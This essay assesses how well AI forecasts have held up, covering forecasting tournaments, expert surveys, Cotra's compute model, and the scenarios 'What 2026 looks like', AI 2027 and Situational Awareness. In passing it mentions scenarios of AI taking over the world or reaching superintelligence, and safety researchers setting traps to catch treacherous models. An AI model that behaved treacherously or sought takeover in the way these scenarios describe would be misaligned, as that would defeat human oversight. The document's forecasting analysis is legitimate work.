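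By 2025 the answers to 38 of the 172 questions were known, including four about AI. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had assigned to what actually happened:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
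| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off. The four errors are related, because all four outcomes depended on how quickly language models would improve at reading and reasoning. A single wrong belief about that would have made every forecast in the table wrong.

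The participants also overestimated progress in other fields, so they were not cautious about new technology in general. The superforecasters' median forecast was that direct air capture would remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2024, and the experts' median was 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. The participants also expected clean hydrogen to be cheaper than it was.

Across all 38 questions, the superforecasters and the experts were about equally accurate. Both easily beat a sample of educated members of the public, but individual participants did no better than two mechanical rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that continued the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but not enough to beat the trend rule.

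The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the choice of questions, many of which concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Assuming no change works very well for a question like whether a nuclear weapon will go off next year. The result therefore doesn't show that a trend line would have predicted the olympiad gold medal, since there was hardly a trend to continue in 2022.

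There is other evidence that AI is harder to forecast than most subjects. Alexander cites an analysis of 1,373 yes-or-no questions on Metaculus, 56 of them about AI. The site's forecasts beat a simple statistical rule in both groups, but the advantage on AI questions was only about 70% as large. However, these particular AI questions may just have been more difficult.

### One year ahead

Around the end of 2024, the website AI Digest asked people to forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. Most of the 421 respondents had heard of the survey through the site's newsletter or its posts on X. Epoch AI describes them as fairly junior. About three quarters had some professional or academic experience of AI, and most of those had five years or less.

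| Measure | At the start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning engineering; 1 is a strong human solution) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing faults in real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (professional hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
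| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The forecast for FrontierMath looks remarkably accurate, but many respondents had help from a result announced while the survey was open. OpenAI's o3 model raised the best score from 2% to 24%. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that 275 people on the leaderboard made their predictions after the announcement and 138 before it.

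The respondents were much less accurate about biology. OpenAI rates the risk that its models could help make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. The respondents gave a 30% chance that it would raise this rating from "medium" to "high", and it did so within the year. Many had argued that models wouldn't invent new threats, which seems to have been correct, but OpenAI's definition of "high" also covered help for people with only basic training.

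The three companies' annualised revenue (one month's revenue multiplied by 12) was 1.9 times the forecast, and almost half of that error came from the starting figure. The survey gave a starting total of $4.7 billion, using a figure for OpenAI from August 2024. Epoch AI puts the total at the end of that year at about $6.4 billion, so the starting figure was too low by a factor of 1.36. Respondents then expected revenue to grow by a factor of 3.4, but it grew by a factor of about 4.8, which is 1.4 times the growth they expected. Multiplying the two errors gives the overall error of 1.9.

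### Forecasts for 2026

The forecasts for 2025 were about right on benchmarks, but most of the forecasts for 2026 have been too low. The researcher Ajeya Cotra published her 2026 forecasts in January of that year on her blog, Planned Obsolescence. Todd, who writes about AI and careers, had made his as a member of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The Forecasting Research Institute started LEAP in 2025 to survey the same experts, superforecasters and members of the public repeatedly. The table also includes two forecasts from groups on the panel.

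| Measure | Forecaster | Forecast for end of 2026 | Latest known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Cotra | 169 | 174 (November) |
| Revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | Cotra | $110 billion | Over $100 billion (July) |
| Revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | LEAP superforecasters | $90 billion | $100 billion (July) |
| FrontierMath | Todd | 32% | 94% (September) |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (programming contests) | Todd | 23% | 53% (already in 2025) |
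| METR time horizon at 80% success | LEAP experts | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours (May) |

Todd had been more optimistic than most of the panel about both FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro. He gives two reasons for his errors. First, progress sped up in 2024, and he assumed a pace halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the faster pace continued. Second, he treated a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark as small, although the score had doubled and a few more doublings would take it most of the way to the top. Forecasters did better on the wider economy, and most correctly expected little effect on employment or total output by now.

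Cotra forecast that the longest time horizon METR measures at 50% success would reach 24 hours. The longest at the time was just under five hours, and the older trend implied somewhat less than 20 by December. Less than two months later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called the forecast much too conservative because of METR's result for Claude Opus 4.6. But METR's estimates for such strong models are so uncertain that the forecast may be hard to grade. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds in its full title that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

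Cotra also listed ten tasks, giving AI about an 80% chance of doing each of the first five by the end of the year and about a 20% chance for each of the others. By August, AI had clearly done two of the likely ones, finishing a Pokémon game and solving the hardest olympiad problem. It could probably do a third, making a simple but sellable "visual novel" game from a one-paragraph prompt. A coherent four-minute video with two characters looked likely by December. Of the unlikely tasks, AI had arguably done only one, producing original mathematics good enough for a leading journal, and there was some doubt about whether it could explain its results well enough to write the paper. Planned Obsolescence estimated that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than Cotra had expected.

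### What the expert panel expects now

LEAP's eighth round ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. When it opened, the longest time horizon METR had measured at 80% success was 1.5 hours. Before it closed, METR had measured 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, close to what the panel expected for the end of the year.

The panel in Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) also forecast when the horizon would reach eight hours. The median expert said 2030, the median superforecaster 2028 and the median member of the public 2037. These dates are all later than a simple trend implies. If the horizon doubled every seven months, as METR's longest horizons at 50% success did from 2019 to early 2025, it would grow from 1.5 hours to eight in about 17 months, by September 2027. Starting from the Mythos result, it would reach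 eight hours in early 2027. The panel was therefore expecting progress to slow down, but it had not slowed by May.

The panel's median date of 2050 for general AI is conditional on its arriving before 2100, which the experts gave an 80% chance. Without that condition, their median is roughly 2057. The question also asks when more than half of the panel will agree that general AI exists, which could be some time after it first exists.

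Such questions are easy to misreport. The Forecasting Research Institute asked panelists what share of the panel would choose "rapid progress" as the best description of 2030, but its first results presented the answers as the probability of rapid progress. If all the panelists think rapid progress has a 23% chance, they shouldn't predict that 23% of the panel will later say it happened, because by then nearly all of them will probably agree on whether it did. The institute corrected the report after a reader objected, according to comments under *Introducing LEAP*.

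The panel's views are shifting slowly. Between mid-2025 and spring 2026, the share of experts who thought that by 2040 AI would most likely be a "technology of the century", comparable to electricity, rose from 38% to 53%. The Forecasting Research Institute's two later rounds deal less with pace. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers catastrophes, cybercrime and threats to democracy, and *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* covers possible benefits, including a ten-year gain in life expectancy if progress is rapid.

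### Cotra's model

Surveys and tournaments collect judgements whose reasons are mostly hidden. In 2020 Cotra, then at the charitable foundation Open Philanthropy, tried to make the reasoning explicit with a model based on computing power. The model estimates when someone will be able to afford to train "transformative" AI, which Alexander describes as AI that can do everything as well as people.

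The model first estimates how much arithmetic the human brain does, how efficient an artificial network is by comparison, and how much more computing it takes to train a network than to run it. Together these give the training compute required. The compute a developer can afford grows each year because chips get cheaper, the economy grows and investors put a larger share of it into AI. Better algorithms meanwhile reduce the requirement. The forecast is the year when

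affordable compute × gain from better algorithms ≥ compute required with 2020 methods

Some invented numbers show how this works. Training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP. Suppose transformative AI needs 3 × 10³³ FLOP with 2020 methods, which is ten billion times as much, or about 33 doublings. If every 2.5 years the price of computing halves, budgets double and algorithms become twice as efficient, effective compute doubles 1.2 times a year. It would reach the requirement after 28 years, in about 2048. Every extra factor of ten in the requirement adds almost three years.

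Nobody knows to within a factor of ten, or even a thousand, how much computation it would take to train transformative AI. Cotra therefore used a wide range of estimates, and the model's median date for transformative AI was 2052.

Some of the inputs can already be graded, although the date can't be yet. Cotra assumed that better algorithms would halve the compute needed for a given result every two to three years. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) estimated that for language models it had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. Over five years, halving every 2.5 years cuts the compute needed by a factor of 4, while halving every eight months cuts it by a factor of about 180. In the invented example, switching to the faster rate moves the date from 2048 to 2034.

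In 2022 Cotra moved her own median for transformative AI to 2040, partly because the GPT models had impressed her, she had lowered the bar for "transformative", and she had overestimated what computing cost in 2020. Alexander was disappointed because he had hoped an explicit model would be less sensitive to the news than people's guesses. But two of these changes corrected a definition and a number stated in the model, and nobody can correct a survey median that way. By January 2026 Cotra gave a 5% chance that AI would outperform the world's leading expert in every field before the end of that year.

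However, building a model doesn't guarantee a sensible date. Grace and colleagues list other models whose median dates are 2064, after 2100 and after 3000. The models differ mainly in what their builders thought was the bottleneck, such as computing power, the ability to copy a brain, or the number of new insights still needed.

Cotra's model also treats the growth rates as given, which is a problem if AI itself starts to speed up research. METR estimated in autumn 2026 that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it had historically, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times as fast. It guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the increase. In response, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) moved its date for AI that could replace a company's best human researchers to 2027.

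### Why the one-year forecasts looked better

An error in a growth rate compounds, so a forecast that looks fairly accurate after one year can be far off after five. If a forecaster expects time horizons to double every seven months and they actually double every four, the true figure will be 2.4 times the forecast after one year and 86 times the forecast after five.

One-year questions also used precise tests with recent scores. Respondents to the AI Digest survey could look up the latest FrontierMath result and estimate how much it would rise. HLMI has no current score, so respondents have to guess both how far away it is and how fast AI is approaching it.

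Percentages also make the benchmark forecasts look more accurate than they were. A score can't go above 100%, so even a large error near the top covers only a few points. Odds, the ratio of right answers to wrong ones, have no such ceiling. The forecast for Cybench was 62%, or odds of 1.6, and the result was 82%, or odds of 4.6. The actual odds were therefore 2.8 times the forecast. For OSWorld the ratio is about 1.8. By this measure, the survey's error on OSWorld was about as large as its well-known error on revenue, a factor of 1.9, and its error on Cybench was larger. The forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were still very accurate.

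The length of a forecast doesn't fully explain its accuracy, as two sets of predictions for FrontierMath show. Around the end of 2024, the AI Digest respondents predicted a score of 40% by the end of 2025, which was almost exactly right. In August 2025, with eight more months of evidence, Todd predicted 32% for the end of *2026*, and most of the LEAP panel predicted lower scores. AI passed these later forecasts a year early.

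Half of the AI Digest respondents expected HLMI by 2030, while the 2023 AI Impacts survey, which used the same definition, produced a date of 2047. People who follow an AI newsletter and volunteer for a forecasting survey are more likely than a typical conference author to expect fast progress. Progress was fast, so that expectation may have helped them more than any forecasting skill. Within the group, though, people who expected HLMI by 2030 did no better than those who expected it later.

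One year is also too short to tell a good forecaster from a lucky one. Cotra came third in the AI Digest survey even though her 2025 forecasts were too high on almost every benchmark. Her 2026 forecasts were mostly too low. A consistently somewhat optimistic forecaster would have looked worse than her in 2025 and better in 2026.

The fairest comparisons are between groups that answered the same questions at the same time, as in the 2022 tournament, where the experts gave the actual AI outcomes two and a half times as much probability as the superforecasters did. Comparing dates across surveys can be badly misleading. In 2023, AI researchers gave 2047 as the date for machines that can do every task, including physical ones. In 2026, after three years in which AI had advanced faster than most forecasters expected, the LEAP experts gave 2050 for AI that does only non-physical work. The LEAP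 panel had raised its estimate of AI's impact over the previous nine months, so the later date does not show that experts had become more pessimistic.

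## How well written scenarios predicted the sequence

Surveys and tournaments cover events one at a time, so they reveal little about how forecasters expect one event to lead to the next. Some forecasters have instead written scenarios, which tell the future as a story. *What 2026 looks like* (Kokotajlo, 2021), the best-known scenario about AI, dates from August 2021, fifteen months before ChatGPT. It describes the years 2022 to 2026 in turn, from the first giant multimodal models to AI assistants that work. Daniel Kokotajlo was then at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, and later worked for OpenAI.

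### One year at a time

Kokotajlo began by writing the most plausible history of 2022 he could think of. He then assumed that all of it had happened, wrote 2023 on that basis, and continued this way to 2026. Unlike most storytellers, he did not choose an ending first and arrange events to reach it.

In terms of probability, the story is a chain:

P(story) = P(2022) × P(2023 | 2022) × … × P(2026 | 2022 to 2025)

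A language model's probability for a sentence has the same form, with tokens in place of years. The product shrinks quickly as terms are added. If a story makes 35 independent claims, each with an 80% chance of being right, the author should expect 28 to come true, but the chance that all 35 do is 0.04%. A detailed scenario is almost certain to be wrong somewhere, so graders have to judge how much of it came true.

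Writing a scenario forces the forecaster to decide what has to happen first, including what models can do in 2025, who paid to train them and where the chips came from. A single probability, such as a 30% chance of useful AI assistants by 2026, leaves those steps open. In an interview with Collier (2026), *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, Kokotajlo said that writing the steps down can make a strange outcome look more plausible or expose plot holes that the writer can't fix. It can also raise new questions. Kokotajlo only thought to ask what chatbots would say about their own feelings when his scenario reached 2026 and hundreds of millions of people were talking to them.

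A scenario usually comes without probabilities, so nobody can calculate a Brier score for it, and a claim the author thought 51% likely looks the same as one the author was sure of. Each detail added to a scenario also makes it less likely to be true, but psychologists have found that added detail often makes people believe a story more.

### The story beside the events

| Year in the story | Claim | What happened |
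|---|---|---|
| 2022 | OpenAI, Google, Facebook and DeepMind all have giant multimodal transformers | DeepMind published Flamingo in April 2022; GPT-4's image input and Gemini reached users in late 2023 |
| 2022 | Fine-tuned chatbots are fun but erratic | ChatGPT came out in November 2022 |
| 2023 | Hype is "insane", and revenue can repay training costs in about a year | OpenAI's annualised revenue passed $2 billion by the end of 2023, against training costs above $100 million |
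| 2024 | The largest training run uses about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Llama 3.1 used about 3.8 × 10²⁵; others were probably larger |
| 2024 | The US and China fight over chips, with export controls | The US restricted exports in October 2022 |
| 2024 | New factories ease the chip shortage | The shortage got worse |
| 2025 | Developers run models for longer instead of making them bigger | OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, and other reasoning models followed in 2025 |
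| 2025 | AI plays the negotiation game Diplomacy as well as experts | Meta's Cicero did so in November 2022, with a caveat |
| 2026 | AI assistants finally work for serious tasks | Coding and computer-use agents became widely useful in 2025 and 2026 |
| 2024–26 | AI propaganda splits the internet into separate territories | It didn't |

Kokotajlo's figure for the largest training run, 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, has held up well. Meta trained the largest Llama 3.1 model, with 405 billion parameters, on 15.6 trillion tokens, which comes to 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP by the formula C = 6ND. Kokotajlo gave his largest model half a trillion parameters, which by the same formula implies about 17 trillion tokens, so his figures roughly describe Llama 3.1 three years before its release. Some of this must be luck, because he never mentioned a number of tokens, and in 2021 developers were still training their largest models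 on about 300 billion. The match is also imperfect, since Llama 3.1 took in only text.

His claim that nobody would train anything substantially bigger in 2024 is more doubtful. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Its training run was probably much larger, and much of it must have taken place in 2024.

The story also leaves a jump in model size unexplained, which its method should have exposed. The biggest models have half a trillion parameters in 2023, nothing substantially bigger appears in 2024, and then in 2025 the models are "trillions of parameters big already".

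Multimodal models came later than Kokotajlo expected, though how much later depends on whether we count from when they were trained or from when most people could use them. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, but most people couldn't give it images until September 2023. In a comment added to *What 2026 looks like*, Kokotajlo conceded that he had expected the models of December 2022 to be somewhat better than those the public could use.

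It is possible to put a rough number on how well he predicted the order. Take six of the milestones in the table: widely available multimodal models, hype and revenue, export controls, longer running, Diplomacy and working assistants. They form 15 pairs, and the story puts 14 of these in different years. Events came in the predicted order for nine pairs and in the opposite order for four, and in one pair both milestones arrived in 2023. All four errors involve export controls or Diplomacy, which came in late 2022, two or three years early. Without those two, the order has no mistakes. (Six milestones are very few, of course, and a different choice would give a different count.)

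### Right destination, wrong road

Kokotajlo expected developers to build agents by combining large pretrained models with the game-playing programs of the 2010s. In his story, they first train a model to play Diplomacy, then many more games, and the same technology makes assistants work.

Cicero did play well in 2022, though Kokotajlo pointed out to Collier that its opponents didn't know they were facing a program and might have exploited it if they had. But it had little to do with the assistants that followed, which developers trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and web research. Kokotajlo was right that a pretrained model plus training by reward would produce an agent, but wrong to expect that the training would be on games.

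He now thinks he should have calculated the cost more carefully. At LLaVA-1.5's 576 tokens per picture and ten pictures a second, an hour of play uses about 21 million tokens. At a hypothetical price of $1 per million tokens, that hour would cost $21, about as much as a month of ChatGPT's basic paid plan, and few users would pay that much for a companion in *Minecraft*.

He did better with a vaguer idea he called "bureaucracies", programs in which one model calls another, a third checks the work, and each leaves notes for the next step. In the story, models that write notes to themselves get distracted and drift into gibberish in 2024, and by 2025 improving such systems is the field's main work. Developers now call these systems agent frameworks, and the notes resemble the written reasoning of models like o1. His timing was about a year late.

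Kokotajlo's predictions about the physical world were poor, sometimes too optimistic and sometimes too cautious. In his scenario, new factories ended the chip shortage in 2024. Of seven that opened between 2022 and 2024, only three seem able to make chips relevant to AI, and none can make the most advanced ones. He also wrote that self-driving cars were nowhere in sight in 2023, but in August of that year the American company Waymo got permission to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco. Collier suggested that people who expect fast AI progress tend to underestimate how long physical things take. Kokotajlo disagreed, citing his caution about self-driving cars, though that prediction was too cautious.

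### The missing propaganda

A large part of the story is about persuasion. From 2024 onward, governments and political campaigns fine-tune models to change people's opinions, and chatbots and newsfeeds "nudge" their users toward approved views. By 2026 the internet has split into four territories, belonging to the Western left, the Western right, the Chinese Communist Party and Vladimir Putin. A Christian Coalition has its own email service, social network and payment system. Most people stay inside one territory, and Western politics is close to paralysis. (Kokotajlo also mentioned "Harris' election" in 2024. He was apparently right about the candidate and wrong about the winner.)

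Little of this happened. Some users left Twitter for Bluesky after Elon Musk bought it, and others had already gone to Truth Social. But people with opposing politics still share the largest platforms, and the partial split didn't need AI. Kokotajlo told Collier that he "basically missed this". He said that in 2021 many technology companies seemed to be using moderation to push left-wing views, and he assumed they would continue and get better at it. Then the practice became unfashionable, and some of the companies changed sides.

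Collier adds the technical reason that developers have had trouble making models partisan, because models absorb similar views from similar training text. A Chinese developer told her that the official line is only a crude outer layer on Chinese models.

Kokotajlo hasn't entirely given up the forecast. He thinks AI propaganda might be as widespread as he predicted without anyone having noticed, because the people who run bots don't publish their results. A forecast that could be true without anyone noticing is almost impossible to grade. But in 2021 he predicted much more visible effects, including separate email services and a country near civil war, and he was wrong about those.

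He did better on a smaller social prediction. In the story's 2025, safety researchers set traps to see whether models will behave treacherously, and people argue about what the confusing results mean. Both Collier and Kokotajlo thought this description fit the real 2025.

### Grading the story

In February 2025 an outside reader extracted 35 claims about 2022 to 2024 from the story and graded them:

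| Year | Correct | Partly correct or ambiguous | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| **Total** | **19** | **9** | **7** |

(The grader's printed totals for the last two columns were 8 and 6, but the rows add up to 9 and 7.)

The share of fully correct claims fell from 78% in the first year to 50% and then 44%. Some decline is normal, because each year of the story builds on earlier errors. Technical claims were more accurate than claims about society, and the grader thought the story was, if anything, too cautious about AI's future abilities.

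The grader also rated each claim's difficulty from 1 (already generally known) to 5 (not suggested by any trend). Multiplying correctness (0 to 2) by difficulty gave an average of 3.37 out of a possible 10. The science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov had scored 2.50 by the same method, but he was predicting 36 years ahead on average, so the comparison means little.

Dividing 3.37 by the average correctness of 1.43 gives about 2.4, the typical difficulty of the claims that came true. On the grader's scale, 2 means that experts already agreed and 3 means speculative but on trend. Most of Kokotajlo's successes were therefore extensions of trends that specialists knew about, rather than wild guesses. He followed those trends further than most people did and put them in order.

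These grades are rough, because the grader spent about an hour on them and relied mostly on intuition. The grader marked as wrong the claim that hype would fade in 2024 as growth in chatbot use slowed, but a reader replied that the claim seemed "completely on the money". To support the predicted size of the largest training run, the grader first cited a model trained with less than a tenth of that compute, and a reader later suggested a better example. The choice of which claims to grade was also subjective. When the grader had OpenAI's o3-mini extract the predictions, it found two that the grader had missed and overlooked others.

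Nor was the grading fully independent. The grader changed several scores after showing them to the superforecaster Eli Lifland, who was already working with Kokotajlo on his next scenario. (Lifland hadn't checked every claim and didn't endorse every score.)

The outside reader had found barely more than half of the claims fully correct, but a less careful verdict became better known. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* summed up the 2021 story with "He got it all right." The post qualified this in the next line, and listed as errors the export controls and Diplomacy program that came earlier than predicted and the predicted propaganda that did not appear. The blog's author, Alexander, had by then joined Kokotajlo's project as a volunteer.

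Kokotajlo's own assessment in 2026 falls somewhere in between. He told Collier that events had followed the story more closely than he expected, that he had been lucky with the exact years, and that the claims about chips were "insufficiently quantitative" to judge properly. He takes the most credit for predicting the main line of development, in which programs that predict text become chatbots, then learn to work through problems in writing, then become agents. That seems fair, since this was the most important part of the story and he got the order right.

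None of these gradings cover Kokotajlo's unfinished chapter on 2027, in which AI takes over the world. In a later comment he said this was the natural continuation of the story, with his median date for general AI at about 2029 when he wrote. Readers who admire the story for its accuracy are therefore judging its first five years without its most dramatic claim, the takeover in the sixth.

### *AI 2027*

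The AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo founded after leaving OpenAI, published the sequel, *AI 2027*, in April 2025. In the scenario, agents improve gradually through 2025 and 2026. In early 2027, AI takes over the coding at a fictional American company called OpenBrain. This speeds up AI research so much that AI passes human level in the middle of the year and reaches superintelligence by early 2028. China steals the leading model, both countries cut corners on safety, and the story splits into a disastrous ending and a better one.

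According to Astral Codex Ten, Kokotajlo's median forecast moved to 2028 while the team was writing AI 2027, and others on the team had later dates. They kept 2027 in the title because it was still his most likely year, and because rewriting the story would have been annoying. The post suggested reading it as an "80th percentile fast" scenario, meaning that the team saw about one chance in five of events moving at least that quickly. If the events don't happen by the end of 2027, the team's forecasts will have been less wrong than the title suggests.

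In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project graded the first nine months of its own scenario. It compared the actual pace of each measure with the pace in the scenario, so 1 means on schedule and 0.5 means half speed. The overall result was about 0.65.

The individual predictions behind that figure varied widely in accuracy. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, ahead of the $18 billion in the scenario. The best score on SWE-bench Verified was predicted to rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025, but it reached only 74.5%, less than a fifth of the predicted gain. The coding time horizon was either on schedule (1.04) or well behind (0.66), depending on whether it is compared with what the scenario's underlying model should have shown or with the published graph, which contained an error. The lower figure is the fairer grade, because a reader in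 April 2025 could only have seen the graph.

The grade also depends on how the scores are averaged. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, where progress was mostly on schedule. The simple average of all 15 scores is 0.75, and the median is 0.84. The authors preferred to average within categories first, which lowered their own grade.

They converted the pace into dates by lengthening the scenario's timeline. Its takeoff begins in January 2027, 21 months after publication. At 65% speed, those 21 months become about 32, which moves the start of takeoff to the end of 2027, with superintelligence following in mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, they got mid-2028 to mid-2030. Letting readers measure progress and adjust the remaining dates is perhaps the best practical use of a scenario, but it works only if events happen in roughly the predicted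 order.

AI 2027 got the order of events in 2025 mostly right, but much of it was easy to predict. Agents that order food and book trips appeared, worked unreliably and found few regular users, while coding agents sold very well. AI 2027 acknowledges that its description of how companies train models to follow written rules was already true when it was published. It overestimated the leading company's advantage. Its fictional leader, OpenBrain, is three to nine months ahead of its rivals, whereas the real leaders were within about two months of each other.

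Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that by August events were moving at 70% to 90% of the scenario's speed. The increase partly reflects their decision to drop older predictions from the calculation, including the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, which had done badly. They judged the chapter on early 2026, "Coding Automation", very accurate. The next chapter, "China Wakes Up", was less accurate. In it, the Chinese government merges the country's AI projects and concentrates its computing power, but they reported no sign of this. The scenario was about right on how far China lagged, which was roughly four months by one measure, compared with six in the story.

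### From 2027 to 2029 and back

AI Futures Project kept changing its forecasts while it graded the scenario. The main milestone was the "automated coder", the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the model behind *AI 2027* had. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median moved earlier again, from late 2029 to mid-2028, and in August 2026 it was November 2027. Lifland's median was still January 2030, with a 10% chance that the milestone would come after October 2070.

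METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) then estimated that AI progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI alone was multiplying the pace by 1.7 (AI's 80% share of a doubling is 2 to the power 0.8, or 1.74). By their reckoning, the scenario doesn't reach that level until five months later. Less than three months earlier, their own model had put the chance of such a speed-up by November at less than 4%, even in Kokotajlo's version, which was the most aggressive.

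All of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. Such a system could replace a company's best human researchers, which is a higher bar than the automated coder. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028.

The update deserves to be taken seriously because the forecasters had also moved their dates later when the evidence pointed that way. But it relies heavily on one estimate, of how much AI speeds up research. In February and August, this measure had been among the furthest behind the scenario, partly because the forecasters had lowered their estimate of where it stood in early 2025. By November they had it five months ahead. Part of that change may be real acceleration, and part must come from how hard the effect is to measure. METR's own range was wide. Researchers at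 both METR and Anthropic were uncertain how to interpret the evidence METR had found most informative, and Anthropic removed most of it before publication to avoid helping competitors, so outsiders can't check the estimate that moved the forecast most.

Several simpler methods give similar dates. Extending the recent rate of progress in a straight line predicts a superhuman researcher by the end of 2027, and extending employees' estimates of how much AI speeds up their work predicts one in mid-2028. These methods aren't independent, since most use data from inside Anthropic.

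Kokotajlo told Collier that *AI 2027* covers fewer years than his first story but more technological change. So far, only its predictions about agents, revenue and data centres can be checked. The part that made it famous, in which automated AI research speeds up further AI research, starts next year.

### *Situational Awareness*

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the long essay *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. It is an argument with dates attached more than a year-by-year story, but it too describes a sequence, in which computing power leads to general AI, general AI to an intelligence explosion, and the explosion to a government takeover of the field. Two years later, a reader who runs a website that tracks the essay graded eight of its predictions:

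| Prediction | Verdict in mid-2026 |
|---|---|
| Models outpace college graduates across knowledge work by 2025 or 2026 | On track |
| Computing power and better algorithms each add about half a factor of ten a year | On track |
| Investment accelerates toward a trillion dollars | On track, ahead of the essay |
| Open models fade, and secret algorithms give the US a lasting lead | Wrong |
| General AI by 2027, able to do an AI researcher's work | Open |
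| The US government starts its own project by 2027 or 2028 | Open |
| Intelligence explosion between 2027 and 2029 | Too early |
| Superintelligence and decisive military advantage in the 2030s | Too early |

Only four of the eight predictions could be graded, and two of the three successes were continuations of trends visible in 2024. Each half of the second prediction is half an order of magnitude a year, or about 3.2 times, and together they multiply to ten times a year. The 3.2 figure is close to the actual improvement in language-model algorithms, which is 2.8 times a year if the compute they need halves every eight months. The verdict on knowledge work rests mainly on benchmarks, and agents still failed most long computer tasks in 2026, so a stricter grader might have left it undecided.

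The essay's one clear failure was Aschenbrenner's expectation that the leading models would stay far ahead of anything an opponent could download. This was why he wanted companies to guard their algorithms and model weights like state secrets. By mid-2026, according to the scorecard, the best Chinese open models were three to six months behind. That result favours *AI 2027*, which included a gap of about six months in its story. One reader objected that the open models were much further behind in practice and that investors clearly still believed in a proprietary advantage. The grader had stated in advance that a gap of more than 18 months for two generations of models in a row would reverse the verdict.

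Some verdicts went out of date almost immediately. The scorecard put AI revenue far behind Aschenbrenner's figure of $100 billion a year, citing a combined figure of about $45 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic in the spring. By July the two companies together had reached $100 billion. Aschenbrenner's forecast was for a single large company, so his date was still too early, but by much less than the scorecard implied.

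### How much a good record proves

People remember the scenarios that came true. If 20 people each write one, and each has a 5% chance of looking prophetic by luck, there is a 64% chance that at least one will. Kokotajlo wrote his for a workshop where others were writing scenarios too, and few people discuss theirs today. Luck of this kind explains one spectacular hit better than it explains 19 correct claims out of 35. But many of those claims depended on a single belief, that large pretrained models would continue to improve and become useful, so anyone who held it in 2021 had a good chance of getting a whole group of them right.

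Vague wording can also raise a scenario's score. One of the 35 claims was "The hype is building", which would have been hard to mark wrong in any year since 2012. The figure of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP was a much riskier prediction, because an error of a factor of ten would have been obvious. A scenario with more figures like that would be easier to grade, but it would probably score lower.

Most of the graders had reasons to be generous. The AI Futures Project graded its own work, Alexander had joined the team, and the outside reader consulted Lifland. However, the project published a lower average when a higher one was available, and Kokotajlo volunteered his failed predictions about games, chips and propaganda. Nobody seems to have hidden a large error. The greater risk is that friendly graders will accept an ambiguous claim as roughly correct when a hostile grader would not.

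Kokotajlo anticipated some of this in 2021, writing that anyone who later held the story's errors against him should produce an equally detailed scenario from the same year that did better. That's a reasonable reply to critics who made no forecasts. Few such scenarios exist, and the AI researchers surveyed a year later expected many language abilities to arrive much later than they did. But with so few scenarios to compare, it's harder to tell whether his was unusual or whether most well-informed people would have written something similar.

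Astral Codex Ten names two earlier scenarios, by L Rudolf L and Josh C, as predecessors of *AI 2027*. *My AI Predictions for 2027* (2025), a sceptical list written in response to the scenario, predicted that AI would not outperform most AI researchers or programmers, would not substantially speed up software projects, and would still make mistakes that a five-year-old wouldn't. The prediction about software projects already looks doubtful if METR's estimate is even roughly right. The list also contradicts the scenario's claim that by July 2027 AI will make video games of 2025 quality in a month, so on this point the two disagree about the same product and the same date.

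## What historians say about the pace and the order of events

In 1960 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that in much less than 25 years machines would be technically able to take over every human function in an organisation. He expected more people to work as elephant drivers and wheelbarrow pushers, and fewer as scientists and executives. His date was decades too early, but he was closer on the order in which machines would master different kinds of work, since by 2026 AI was much further ahead in mathematics than in physical work.

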